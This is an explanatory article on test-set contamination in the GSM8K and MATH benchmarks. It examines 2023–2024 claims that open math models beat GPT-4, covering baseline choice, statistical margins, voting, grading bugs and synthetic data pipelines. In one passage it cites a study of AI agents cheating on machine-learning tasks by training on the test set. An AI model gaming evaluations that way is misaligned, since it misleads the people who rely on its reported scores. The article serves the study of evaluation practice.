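# Benchmark contamination and claims that open math models beat GPT-4

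## What do GSM8K and MATH test, and what counts as contamination?

GSM8K and MATH are two public collections of mathematics problems, both from 2021, that researchers use to score language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems from high-school competitions. In 2023, developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, began to announce that they had beaten GPT-4 on one or both tests. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's service. Those announcements are hard to interpret because the problems and their answers are on the open web, where developers get much of their training text. Contamination occurs when test problems, or material equivalent to them, end up in a model's training data, which can raise the model's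 score without making it any better at mathematics.

### The problems and the grading

OpenAI made GSM8K because even the largest models of the day kept failing at multi-step arithmetic. Freelance contractors wrote the first thousand problems, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then helped scale up the work (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). The set has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. The solver has to work out how many cookies each person gets, which is 4 × 24 ÷ 16 = 6. The contractors checked the problems by re-solving one another's, and OpenAI repaired or dropped those on which the answers differed. A second check on a smaller subset still found disagreement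 on 1.7% of problems, so the realistic top score is about 98%.

MATH is a good deal harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, took 12,500 problems from American competitions such as the AMC and the AIME, and set aside 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. An easy-looking one gives Tom a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and asks how many different pairs he can choose. There are six ways to pick two different colours and one way to pick two yellows, so the answer is 7. Six university students who tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator, got between 8 and 18 right. The models of 2021 managed between 3.0% and 6.9%. Extrapolating from the trend, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated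 that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical. (Models passed 40% within about two years, with nothing like that many parameters.)

Software grades both tests by the final answer alone. A MATH solution ends with its answer inside a LaTeX "box" command, so a program can extract the contents and compare them with the key, ignoring spaces and treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. For GSM8K, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used a program that takes the last number in the response, as described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. This takes little computation and mostly works, but it gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number by accident and none to a correct answer in an unexpected format. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*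 that a popular grading program, the LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. They worked with the developers to fix the bug, but some MATH scores that the program produced before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. The usual figure is pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right with one attempt per problem. In majority voting, the developer samples many answers to each problem and submits the most common one. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers, it has a 40% chance of getting credit at pass@1 but is nearly certain to get credit with a vote over a hundred samples. Cobbe and colleagues also reported a more generous figure, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 guesses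 is right, but a user benefits from that only if they know which guess to pick.

Many recent MATH scores cover only 500 of the 5,000 test problems. This subset, MATH-500, comes from an OpenAI project. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to check solutions line by line, using some 800,000 steps that people had labelled as right, wrong or neutral. They worried about overfitting to the 7,500 official training problems, so they moved 4,500 test problems into their training set and kept the remaining 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. This was sensible for their purpose, and the 500 resemble the full test set in subject and difficulty. But they also published the labelled data. Any developer who trains on all of it has trained on nine tenths of the official MATH test set, and can fairly report a score only on the remaining 500.

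### Why the problems have to be new

Developers build a math model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Developers of math models often add extra mathematical text at this stage; Lightman and colleagues used about 1.5 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked questions and answers, usually comes next. People or another model may have written these examples, and those written by a model are called synthetic data. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes solutions like those that reached the correct answer more likely.

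Test material can enter at any of these stages. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers released along with the model's parameters, and found equivalents of problems from a well-known coding test in every stage they looked at (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026).

The answers to the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set are already known, so a model's score is useful as an estimate of how it will do on similar problems. That estimate is no longer reliable once the model has been trained on the test problems. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, calls training on the test set "the cardinal sin of ML evaluation".

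In the simplest case the damage is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of unseen problems that a model can solve, *c* the share of test problems that leaked into its training data, and *m* the share of those leaked problems that it now gets right. Its score on the public test is then

(1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*.

If the model solves 60% of new problems, and a fifth of the test leaked and was fully memorized, it scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68%. The score gap, which is the public score minus the score on an unseen test of equal difficulty, is 8 points. In general the gap is *c*(*m* − *a*), where *c* is the leaked share of the test, *m* is the model's score on leaked problems, and *a* is its score on new ones. The same leak therefore raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. At *a* = 90% it would add only 2 points. This matters when a small model appears to catch up with a large one.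 Contamination is also a matter of degree. The 68% score overstates the model's ability, but the model can still solve 60% of new problems.

### Exact, rephrased and semantic duplicates

The calculation depends on what counts as a leaked problem, and people disagree about that. Suppose a test contains this invented problem: *A baker makes 50 rolls, keeps 8 and packs the rest in bags of 6. She sells each bag for $3. How much money does she take in?* The answer is $21. Training data might contain it in any of these forms.

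| Kind of duplicate | Training item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A baker makes 50 rolls, keeps 8 and packs the rest in bags of 6. She sells each bag for $3. How much money does she take in? | $21 |
| Rephrased | After setting aside 8 of her 50 rolls, a baker fills bags with 6 rolls apiece and charges $3 a bag. What are her earnings? | $21 |
| Semantic | A gardener digs up 100 tulip bulbs, gives 10 away and ties the others in bunches of 9. Each bunch sells for $4. What does he earn? | $40 |

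An exact duplicate contains the test problem word for word, apart from formatting. A rephrased duplicate states the problem in other words but keeps the same numbers and answer. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a GSM8K example in which Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day" in the original and "produce 16 eggs each day" in the copy, with the rest of the text reworded in the same way. A search for matching strings may well miss the copy, even though a person would see at once that it is the same problem.

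"Semantic duplicate" is the broadest term. Spiesberger and colleagues apply it to any training item, however worded, if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. The tulip bulb problem qualifies because the solver subtracts, divides and multiplies in the same order. An exercise asking for a general formula would also qualify. If a seller has *n* items, keeps *k* of them, packs the rest *b* to a bag and charges *p* per bag, the takings are *p*(*n* − *k*)/*b*, and the baker's problem is one instance of this formula.

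Each kind of duplicate can appear with or without its answer. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes leaks of the question alone from leaks of both question and answer.

One objection to the broad definition is that it can count ordinary learning as contamination. A pupil who practises on a problem about tulip bulbs and can then solve a similar one about bread rolls has learned some arithmetic, and nobody would accuse her of cheating. Yang and colleagues found a similar pair of problems in GSM8K. A test problem gives Emil's age and asks for the combined ages of his father and brother; a training problem does the same for Diane, Alex and Allison, with different numbers. They suspected that training on such pairs teaches a memorised procedure, but left open whether to call it contamination.

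Spiesberger and colleagues propose settling the question by experiment. If training on duplicates of some test problems raises a model's scores on the rest of that test but not on related tests, the model has learned patterns specific to that test, which they call shallow generalization. If scores on related tests also rise, the gain looks much more like ordinary learning. This seems the right criterion, though it requires a related test that is a fair comparison.

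### Training on the official training set

GSM8K and MATH each include a training set meant for training models, and Cobbe and colleagues used GSM8K's that way in the paper that introduced it. Xu and colleagues accept this practice but want developers to disclose it. Their real objection is to training on the test set, which can make a benchmark useless. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that GPT-4's training data included part of both training sets, and advises readers to treat GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K as falling between the score of a model given only a few examples in the prompt and that of a model tuned for the benchmark.

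This kind of practice makes the test easier, whether or not it is allowed. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has seen 3 GSM8K-style questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to work out the answer to the next question, while the second can often rely on what they liken to "muscle memory". In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) say that preparing a model for the type of task in a test is "not a malpractice", but argue that different amounts of preparation may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

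Familiarity with the task can have a large effect on scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight math model, with several further fine-tuned versions, which led by 27 points on average. After a round of reinforcement learning to even out the models' familiarity with the task, the lead almost disappeared. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on solutions from a much stronger model, did keep an advantage, so some fine-tuning gains are real, but we can't identify them from a benchmark score alone.

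MATH's training and test sets also overlap. Yang and colleagues used a language model to compare them and found that 79 test problems, or 1.6%, are reworded versions of training problems. For example, one test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the training set has the same problem with "divisible by 11" in place of "multiples of 11". *Learn Beyond The Answer* (2024) searched for matching text instead, and flagged 228 test questions that share a run of 20 consecutive words or tokens with the training set. The two counts measure different things, and some of the 228 may share only stock phrasing. Still, a developer who uses only the official training set, as allowed, will have trained on a small part of the test.

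### The two tests in 2026

Leading models now score close to the ceiling on both tests. Zhang and colleagues noted that top models' reported GSM8K scores were already over 95% by June 2024. Because some of the problems are flawed, this leaves very little room to measure improvement. The tests are now used mainly in research and in work on small models. Schaeffer and colleagues used MATH for experiments on models with 34 to 344 million parameters, and *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used both tests to evaluate a new reasoning method on four open-weight models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

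That last study found strong evidence that the pretraining data of all four models had included parts of both tests. The method brought only modest gains on GSM8K and MATH. The researchers suspect contamination is the cause, since better reasoning helps little with a problem whose answer the model has memorised. Contamination can therefore hide real progress as well as inflate scores.

Newer tests have the same problem. According to Nwadike and colleagues, developers still report their models' reasoning ability as accuracy on a list of tests, which now includes GSM8K, MATH and the AIME, the yearly competition that supplied some of MATH's hardest problems. Each year's AIME problems are new only until they go online and a developer next gathers training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on models that carry out long command-line tasks, shows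 how routine concern about contamination has become. It compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from a dozen groups of tests, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME of 2024 and 2025, to find exact matches, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning.

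## Which open models were said to beat GPT-4, and were the comparisons fair?

Several open-weight models have scored higher than some published GPT-4 score, usually on MATH and seldom on GSM8K. Published MATH scores for GPT-4 range from about 42% to 84%, depending on the version and how researchers tested it, so a claim to have beaten GPT-4 means little unless we know which score the developers compared against. The models behind the best-known claims of early and mid-2024 roughly tied with the GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in March 2023. That was impressive for models that anyone could download, but OpenAI had released much stronger versions by then.

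### The claims

Researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University released WizardMath in August 2023. Its largest model, built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored far below GPT-4. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists it at 81.6% on GSM8K and 22.7% on MATH. The developers kept revising their paper, and a later version of *WizardMath* (2023) reports 92.8% and 58.6% for a model on the same Llama 2 base. That version includes models built on Llama 3.2, so it dates from late 2024 at the earliest. Citing the 2023 paper as proof that WizardMath had beaten GPT-4 in 2023 therefore misdates the claim by at least a year.

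In March 2024, Li and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia announced that the largest version of their rival model, Xwin-Math, had overtaken GPT-4 on MATH. Two Chinese companies compared much smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-4. DeepSeek did so in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and Skywork AI in *Skywork-Math* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the developers' own wording, with pass@1 scores in percent.

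| Date | Model | GSM8K | MATH | What its developers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath 7B | 88.2 | 51.7 | "approaching the performance level of Gemini-Ultra and GPT-4" |
| March 2024 | Xwin-Math-70B | 90.6 | 52.8 | "the first open-source model to outperform GPT-4" on MATH, with GPT-4-0314 named as the version |
| July 2024 | Skywork-Math 7B | 83.9 | 51.2 | "outperforming an early version of GPT-4 on MATH" |
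| Late 2024 or after | WizardMath 70B | 92.8 | 58.6 | "outperforms GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-4-early-version" |
| Late 2024 or after | WizardMath-Mistral 7B | 90.7 | 55.4 | "surpassed GPT-4-0314 on MATH" |

DeepSeek's model scored half a point higher on MATH than Skywork's. Yet DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their model was approaching GPT-4, while Skywork's wrote that theirs had outperformed an early version of it. The claims differ because the two groups chose different GPT-4 scores for comparison.

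The claims are also mostly about one test, GSM8K. WizardMath 70B is the only model in the table that scored above the 92.0% OpenAI reported for GPT-4, and it did so by 0.8 points, or about ten of the 1,319 problems. Li and colleagues list the launch version of GPT-4 at 94.7%, higher than any model in the table.

Later claims compared open models with newer closed models. Developers compared Qwen2.5-Math (September 2024) and DeepSeek's small R1-distilled models (January 2025) with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The revised *WizardMath* paper reports that a version built on Qwen2.5-Math scored 77.8% on MATH, against 76.6% for GPT-4o. The base model matters because some researchers suspect that the Qwen2.5 family memorised test problems.

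### Which GPT-4?

Li and colleagues list three GPT-4 scores on MATH in a single table: 42.5% for the original model, 52.6% for GPT-4-0314 and 64.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the November 2023 version. Xwin-Math-70B scored 52.8%, which is 10.3 points above the original model, 0.2 points above GPT-4-0314 and 11.7 points below GPT-4 Turbo. The paper highlights the 10.3-point lead in the caption of its opening figure and the 0.2-point lead in its introduction, while the 64.5% appears in a footnote and the results table. Skywork's 51.2% is above the lowest of the three GPT-4 scores and below the other two.

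Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, attribute the 42.5% to OpenAI's technical report, and so do Li and colleagues. But neither OpenAI's table of benchmark results nor its table of contamination checks has a row for MATH. The figure more likely comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers tested an early version of GPT-4.

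The 42.5% score looks too low for the GPT-4 that the public could use. The 52.6% score came from the 0314 snapshot, which OpenAI named after the launch date, 14 March 2023. That was the oldest public version, so later upgrades can't explain why it scored ten points above the "original" figure. Zheng and colleagues also got 50.4% from GPT-4 in April 2023, within weeks of the launch. The gap must come from an earlier checkpoint, a different test procedure, or both. Skywork's result is a clear win over 42.5% but only a tie with the 50% to 53% that outsiders measured.

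The next table compares the main scores. Two of its rows come from *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested a version of GPT-4 that can write and run Python programs as it works.

| Version and conditions | GSM8K | MATH | Who gives the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4, as usually quoted | 92.0 | 42.5 | OpenAI (GSM8K), Li and colleagues (both) |
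| GPT-4 in April 2023, complex worked examples in the prompt | 94.9 | 50.4 | Zheng and colleagues |
| The same, with its earlier answers as hints | 95.5 | 53.9 | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-4-0314 | 94.7 | 52.6 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.5 | 57.0 | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 94.8 | 64.5 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | 92.9 | 69.7 | Zhou and colleagues |
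| The same, with self-checking and a vote over 5 (GSM8K) or 16 (MATH) samples | 97.0 | 84.3 | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 96.1 | 76.6 | *WizardMath* |

Reported MATH scores for GPT-4 Turbo differ even when papers name the version. Li and colleagues put the November 2023 version at 64.5%. Zeng and colleagues say they used that version unless they state otherwise, but their table lists GPT-4 Turbo at 57.0%, and elsewhere they put the accuracy of their GPT-4 version at about 50%. The revised *WizardMath* paper lists 64.5% for the January 2024 Turbo version. A model that scored 60% on MATH would therefore have beaten GPT-4 Turbo if the comparison used the 57.0% figure, but not if it used 64.5%.

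Zeng and colleagues also broke the scores down by difficulty. Their small model, Skywork-Math, did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo on the easiest of MATH's five levels (83.5% to 82.8%) but was well behind on the hardest (25.1% to 34.1%).

The claims look even weaker given their timing. When Skywork published in July 2024, GPT-4o had been out for two months and scored some 25 points higher on MATH than Skywork's model. In fairness, Zeng and colleagues did specify "an early version" of GPT-4, though others can easily drop that qualification when they repeat the claim. Their point was that a 7-billion-parameter model could get so far with fine-tuning alone.

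### How large was the lead?

Xwin-Math-70B's lead over GPT-4-0314 was small, at 52.8% to 52.6%. On the full MATH test, that is a difference of 10 problems (2,640 correct answers versus 2,630). On MATH-500, it would be a difference of one (264 versus 263).

Li and colleagues are not entirely clear about which test they used. In a footnote to their early experiments, they say they used the 500-problem subset to save time, but when describing the benchmarks they mention 5,000 test problems. With 500 problems and one answer to each, every score would be a multiple of 0.2%. In their main table, they report 43.7% and 44.9% for two other Xwin models. Neither is a multiple of 0.2%, so they probably used all 5,000 problems, at least for their own models. They don't explain how they obtained the 52.6% for GPT-4-0314, which is possible on a test of either size.

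A score on a finite test is an estimate, and another set of equally hard problems would have given a slightly different one. If a model's score is *p* on *n* problems, the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error of a score near 52.7% on 5,000 problems is 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, which is about 1.0 point on 5,000 problems and 3.2 points on 500. The 0.2-point lead is a fifth of a standard error on the larger test. If the two models were equal in ability, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 84% of the time. To be reasonably confident of a real difference, we would want a gap of about 2 points on the full test, or more than 6 on MATH-500.

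The two scores are not independent, because both models faced the same problems and will tend to solve the easy ones and fail the hard ones. This makes the comparison more precise than the formula suggests. If *d* is the number of problems that one model solved and the other didn't, the standard error of the lead is roughly √*d* problems. A lead of 10 would reach two standard errors only if *d* were at most about 25, so the models would have to agree on at least 99.5% of the test. Two models with different training that each fail nearly half the problems are very unlikely to agree that often, so Xwin-Math-70B and GPT-4-0314 were tied.

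Among the other claims in the first table, WizardMath 70B led GPT-4-0314 by 6.0 points, or about six standard errors, and WizardMath-Mistral led it by 2.8 points, or about three. Skywork's lead over the 42.5% baseline is nearly nine standard errors. Chance can't explain these gaps, though a badly chosen baseline or unequal test conditions still could. The 1.2-point lead over GPT-4o that the *WizardMath* paper reports is about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

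Developers can also choose which result to report after seeing the scores. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on the same data, got 47.7%, 49.9% and 51.2% on MATH, and reported the highest in their abstract. This is normal practice, and much of the spread probably reflects real differences between the models. But the best of several scores tends to be inflated by luck. If three models were equally good, the top score on 5,000 problems could exceed their true ability by up to about 0.6 points on average, which is three times Xwin's margin. The same bias arises when a developer saves many checkpoints during training and reports the one with the highest test score.

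Xwin's scores on the two tests also come from different models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model for GSM8K, on 960,000 synthetic problems derived from that test's training set, and another for MATH, on 480,000 derived from that test's. The row for "Xwin-Math-70B" combines the first model's 90.6% on GSM8K with the second's 52.8% on MATH, while a single GPT-4 model was tested on both. Li and colleagues note that their GSM8K models do considerably worse on MATH. They also trained models on a mixture of both kinds of problem, and comparing those with GPT-4 would have been fairer. On a Hungarian school exam used as an outside check, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than the best of these mixed models.

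### Prompts, tools and repeated tries

GPT-4's scores vary so much partly because people prompted it in different ways. Zheng and colleagues first used a prompt containing worked examples, chosen for their complexity, and GPT-4 scored 50.4% on MATH. Their program then added the model's first answer to the question as a hint ("The answer is near to ...") and kept asking until two answers in a row agreed. This took 2.8 queries per problem on average and raised the score to 53.9%. Xwin's 52.8%, announced eleven months after this April 2023 result, is higher than GPT-4's first score but lower than its second, so changing the prompt was enough to reverse the result.

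Code makes a much bigger difference. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 42.2% on MATH, and 69.7% with Code Interpreter. When they also told the model to verify its answer by writing more code, the score rose to 73.5%. Asking it to verify in words didn't help (69.3%), so the benefit seems to come from running the code. Finally, they sampled 16 solutions to each problem and took a vote that gave verified answers more weight, which raised the score to 84.3%. On GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy, Code Interpreter by itself added less than a point to GPT-4's usual 92.0%.

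Shao, Zeng and their colleagues report their headline scores without code tools or voting, and *WizardMath* applies the same rule to every model in its table. The comparison with GPT-4 without tools is therefore like for like, at least in this respect. But it would not interest someone choosing a model in 2024, who could have used GPT-4 with Code Interpreter.

Voting can also lift an open model's score above GPT-4's. Shao and colleagues raised DeepSeekMath 7B's score on MATH from 51.7% to 60.9% by taking a majority vote over 64 samples. GPT-4-0314 scored 52.6%, but presumably with only one attempt per problem. Shao and colleagues reported the scores with and without voting separately and claimed only to be approaching GPT-4.

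Li and colleagues were less careful when they wrote that their fine-tuned Llama 2 7B had outperformed GPT-4, even the latest version. They trained it on just 7,500 examples, sampled 256 answers to each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any of the 256 was right. By this measure, the model solved 97.7% of GSM8K and 72.0% of MATH. With one answer per problem, it solved 49.5% and 7.9%. A model that gets a problem right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. The results therefore support their argument that the small model can sometimes find the right solution and needs training to find it reliably, but they don't support a comparison with GPT-4's score on single answers.

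Randomness can also affect scores based on a single answer per problem. Most developers make the model choose its likeliest next token at every step, which gives nearly the same answer each time. If they have it sample tokens at random instead, the score changes with the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. In the Llama 2 experiment, one random answer per problem gave 49.5% on GSM8K, while the average over 256 answers was 48.2%. That 1.3-point difference is larger than several of the leads developers have announced.

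A chat model expects its input in a particular template, with set markers around the user's question, and an unfamiliar template can also lower its score. Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both tested their models with exactly the prompt they had used in fine-tuning, an advantage GPT-4 didn't have. Zeng and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 Turbo four worked examples in the prompt, which is a reasonable substitute, but nobody can say how the two compare in their effect on scores.

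### The grading program

Answers on MATH can be intervals or pairs of coordinates as well as plain numbers, so grading programs sometimes score the same answer differently. Zeng and colleagues tried several programs and found that the resulting scores differed by up to 5 percentage points. This is as large as many of the differences between models, so scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. Most tables in this literature still combine the developers' own results for their model with competitors' scores copied from earlier papers.

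Zeng and colleagues used different grading standards for models in the same table. They had trained Skywork-Math to write "The answer is" before its result, and they graded it with a strict program that hardly ever accepts a wrong answer but rejects a fair number of right ones. They graded GPT-4 Turbo by a different standard because it had no training in this format. It is hard to tell which model this favoured, but the strict program probably marked some of Skywork-Math's right answers wrong, so its true score may be higher than 51.2%.

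Bugs in a grading program can distort scores more. The one that Schaeffer and colleagues found in EleutherAI's program could have lowered a perfect model's score by about 30 points. The loss may differ between models because it depends on how each one writes its answers. If someone graded an open model with the faulty program and copied GPT-4's score from a paper that used a different program, the comparison would have been unfair to the open model.

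### GPT-4 had practised too

Most complaints about these comparisons concern the open models, whose developers tuned them on problems derived from the official training sets. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on part of both sets to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. It held back some of the data, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen any particular problem. OpenAI described the total data used from these sets as a tiny fraction of the training budget.

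GPT-4 also had some prior exposure to these benchmarks, though probably far less than the open models. Li and colleagues turned 7,500 MATH training problems into 480,000 synthetic ones and fine-tuned their model only on those, while GPT-4 was trained on at most the original 7,500, among a vast quantity of other text. Zeng and colleagues did not use GSM8K's training problems as a starting point for Skywork's synthetic data, yet the model still scored 83.9% on GSM8K.

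The open models were also trained on output from a later version of GPT-4 than the one they were said to beat. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write their problems and solutions, Zeng and colleagues used the same version for 2.5 million examples, and WizardMath's developers used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. This isn't improper, but it makes the results less surprising.

OpenAI searched GPT-4's pretraining data for GSM8K test problems. It took a random sample of 1,000 problems, drew three 50-character strings from each, and looked for exact matches after removing spaces and symbols. About 1% of the problems matched. Even if those matches are all real leaks and GPT-4 memorised every one, its score would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because it solves about 92% of new problems anyway. However, a search for exact matches can't find reworded copies, and OpenAI published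 no corresponding figure for MATH, the test that nearly all the claims rely on.

Outsiders can't check further because OpenAI has not released the training data. The same doubt applies to most models that do well on MATH. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of language models, found that the best models solved over 90% of the MATH problems it gave them. The problems had been public for years, so it asked whether developers had trained the models on them. It has since archived the benchmark.

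## How do test problems get into a math model's training data?

Test problems can get into a model's training data at every stage of development, even if nobody puts them there on purpose. In pretraining, they come in with the web pages and code that developers collect. In fine-tuning, developers expand a few thousand official training problems into hundreds of thousands of synthetic ones, some of which closely resemble test problems. Reinforcement learning needs large collections of problems with known answers, which can easily include test problems. Even without leaked problems, developers can raise a score by training the model on the type of task in the test or by using test scores to choose between versions of the model.

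### Web pages and code repositories

Many of MATH's problems were online before MATH existed. Students post and discuss solutions to competition problems on forums such as Art of Problem Solving. A developer who deletes every copy of the MATH dataset from a web crawl may therefore still have many of its problems, often with several solutions each. But contractors wrote GSM8K's problems for OpenAI, so most copies on the web probably come from the dataset itself.

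Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, say test problems usually get into training data when crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files from code repositories or pick up blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that discuss the problems. To see how much is online, they ran a web search for each of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They counted a question as found if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They found 13.8% of the questions, including three of the nine on elementary mathematics. The search tool returned only short extracts, so the real share is probably higher. But a question can be online without any developer having trained on it.

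Searches of training data are better evidence. Yang and colleagues looked for reworded copies of HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, in samples of popular pretraining sets. They found copies of 14 problems in 16 gigabytes of code from RedPajama and of 31 problems in 4 gigabytes of The Stack. The full datasets are far larger and probably contain more.

Xu and colleagues tested whether models had already seen math benchmark problems by cutting each problem off at five random points and checking whether the model could produce the next five tokens. Qwen-1.8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, got all five continuations right for 25 problems in the MATH test set, 67 in the MATH training set and 223 in the GSM8K training set. Some of these may be lucky guesses at predictable text, but it is hard to believe that the model had seen none of the problems.

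Some developers now also pretrain models on the kind of data used for fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo included worked questions and answers in their pretraining data. Test problems that leak into a fine-tuning dataset can therefore reach a model during pretraining.

### Growing a synthetic dataset from seed problems

GSM8K and MATH have only about 7,500 training problems each, and models keep improving when trained on far more. Developers therefore use the official problems as seeds and have a stronger model generate variations. The table applies the main methods to the tulip problem from earlier, using invented variations.

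| Method | Resulting training item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed problem | A gardener digs up 100 tulip bulbs, gives 10 away and ties the others in bunches of 9. Each bunch sells for $4. What does he earn? | $40 |
| Rewording | Of his 100 tulip bulbs, a gardener gives away 10. He sells the rest in bunches of 9, at $4 a bunch. How much money does he make? | $40 |
| Working backwards | A gardener digs up 100 tulip bulbs, gives *x* away, ties the others in bunches of 9 and sells each bunch for $4. He earns $40. What is *x*? | 10 |
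| New problem modelled on the seed | A farmer picks 75 apples, keeps 3 and packs the rest in boxes of 8. She sells each box for $5. How much does she earn? | $45 |

In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the first two methods to build MetaMathQA, a dataset of 395,000 items. They had GPT-3.5 reword each seed problem and solve the new version, which they kept only if its answer matched the original's. GPT-3.5 solved 76% of the reworded problems and 81% of the originals, so the rewording mostly preserved the meaning. For the backward problems, they replaced a number with *x*, supplied the original answer and asked for *x*. They also collected many different solutions to the original problems, keeping only those with the right answer.

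The final dataset has 155,000 items with new solutions, 130,000 reworded problems and 110,000 backward ones. On average, each GSM8K seed produced 32 items and each MATH seed about 21.

Li and colleagues wanted entirely new problems for Xwin-Math. They showed GPT-4 Turbo a seed problem and asked for a similar but new one, had it solve the new problem to check that it made sense, and then had it write a step-by-step answer. One seed was about Randy, who has 60 mango trees and "5 less than half as many" coconut trees. GPT-4 Turbo turned this into a problem about Maria, who has 80 apple trees and four less than a third as many cherry trees. During the check, it changed 80 to 81 because 80 isn't divisible by three. The researchers repeated this process until they had 960,000 problems based on GSM8K (about 128 per seed) and 480,000 based on MATH (about 64 per seed).

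For Skywork-Math, Zeng and colleagues combined both approaches with a third, in which GPT-4 rewrites a problem up to five times, for instance by adding a condition or asking for more steps. They then used a varied subset of the synthetic problems as seeds for another round. This gave them 2.1 million items, and they generated 400,000 more from MATH's harder problems. Their original seeds came from MATH's training set and from four other benchmarks: OlympiadBench, AGIEval, SciBench and JEEBench. They say they used only training sets, to prevent leakage. Even so, training on this data prepares a model for those five benchmarks in particular, and its scores on them need to be read with that in mind.

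### How test problems come back

A developer can follow all of these steps without opening the test set and still end up with test problems in the data. The apple problem in the table came from a seed about tulips, but it is solved in exactly the same way as the baker's problem, the earlier example of a test item. This happens because the training and test sets come from the same sources and contain many similar problems. If GPT-4 writes 128 variations on each of 7,473 word problems, some will have the same structure as a test problem, and a few may share its numbers.

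Some seeds are already copies of test problems, since 79 MATH test problems have reworded versions in the training set. For each MATH seed, MetaMathQA contains about 17 new solutions and rewordings that keep the original numbers and answer. If each of the 79 problems has one counterpart among the seeds, roughly 1,300 training items match a test problem in everything but wording.

Combining datasets can make this much worse. Yang and colleagues also searched MathInstruct, a fine-tuning set of 262,000 items drawn from MATH's training set and other material. They found reworded versions of 769 MATH test problems, or 15.4% of the test. MATH's training set accounts for at most about 79 of these, so most of the others probably came from the other material. Anyone who fine-tuned on MathInstruct and reported a MATH score would have trained on these reworded test problems, perhaps without knowing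 it.

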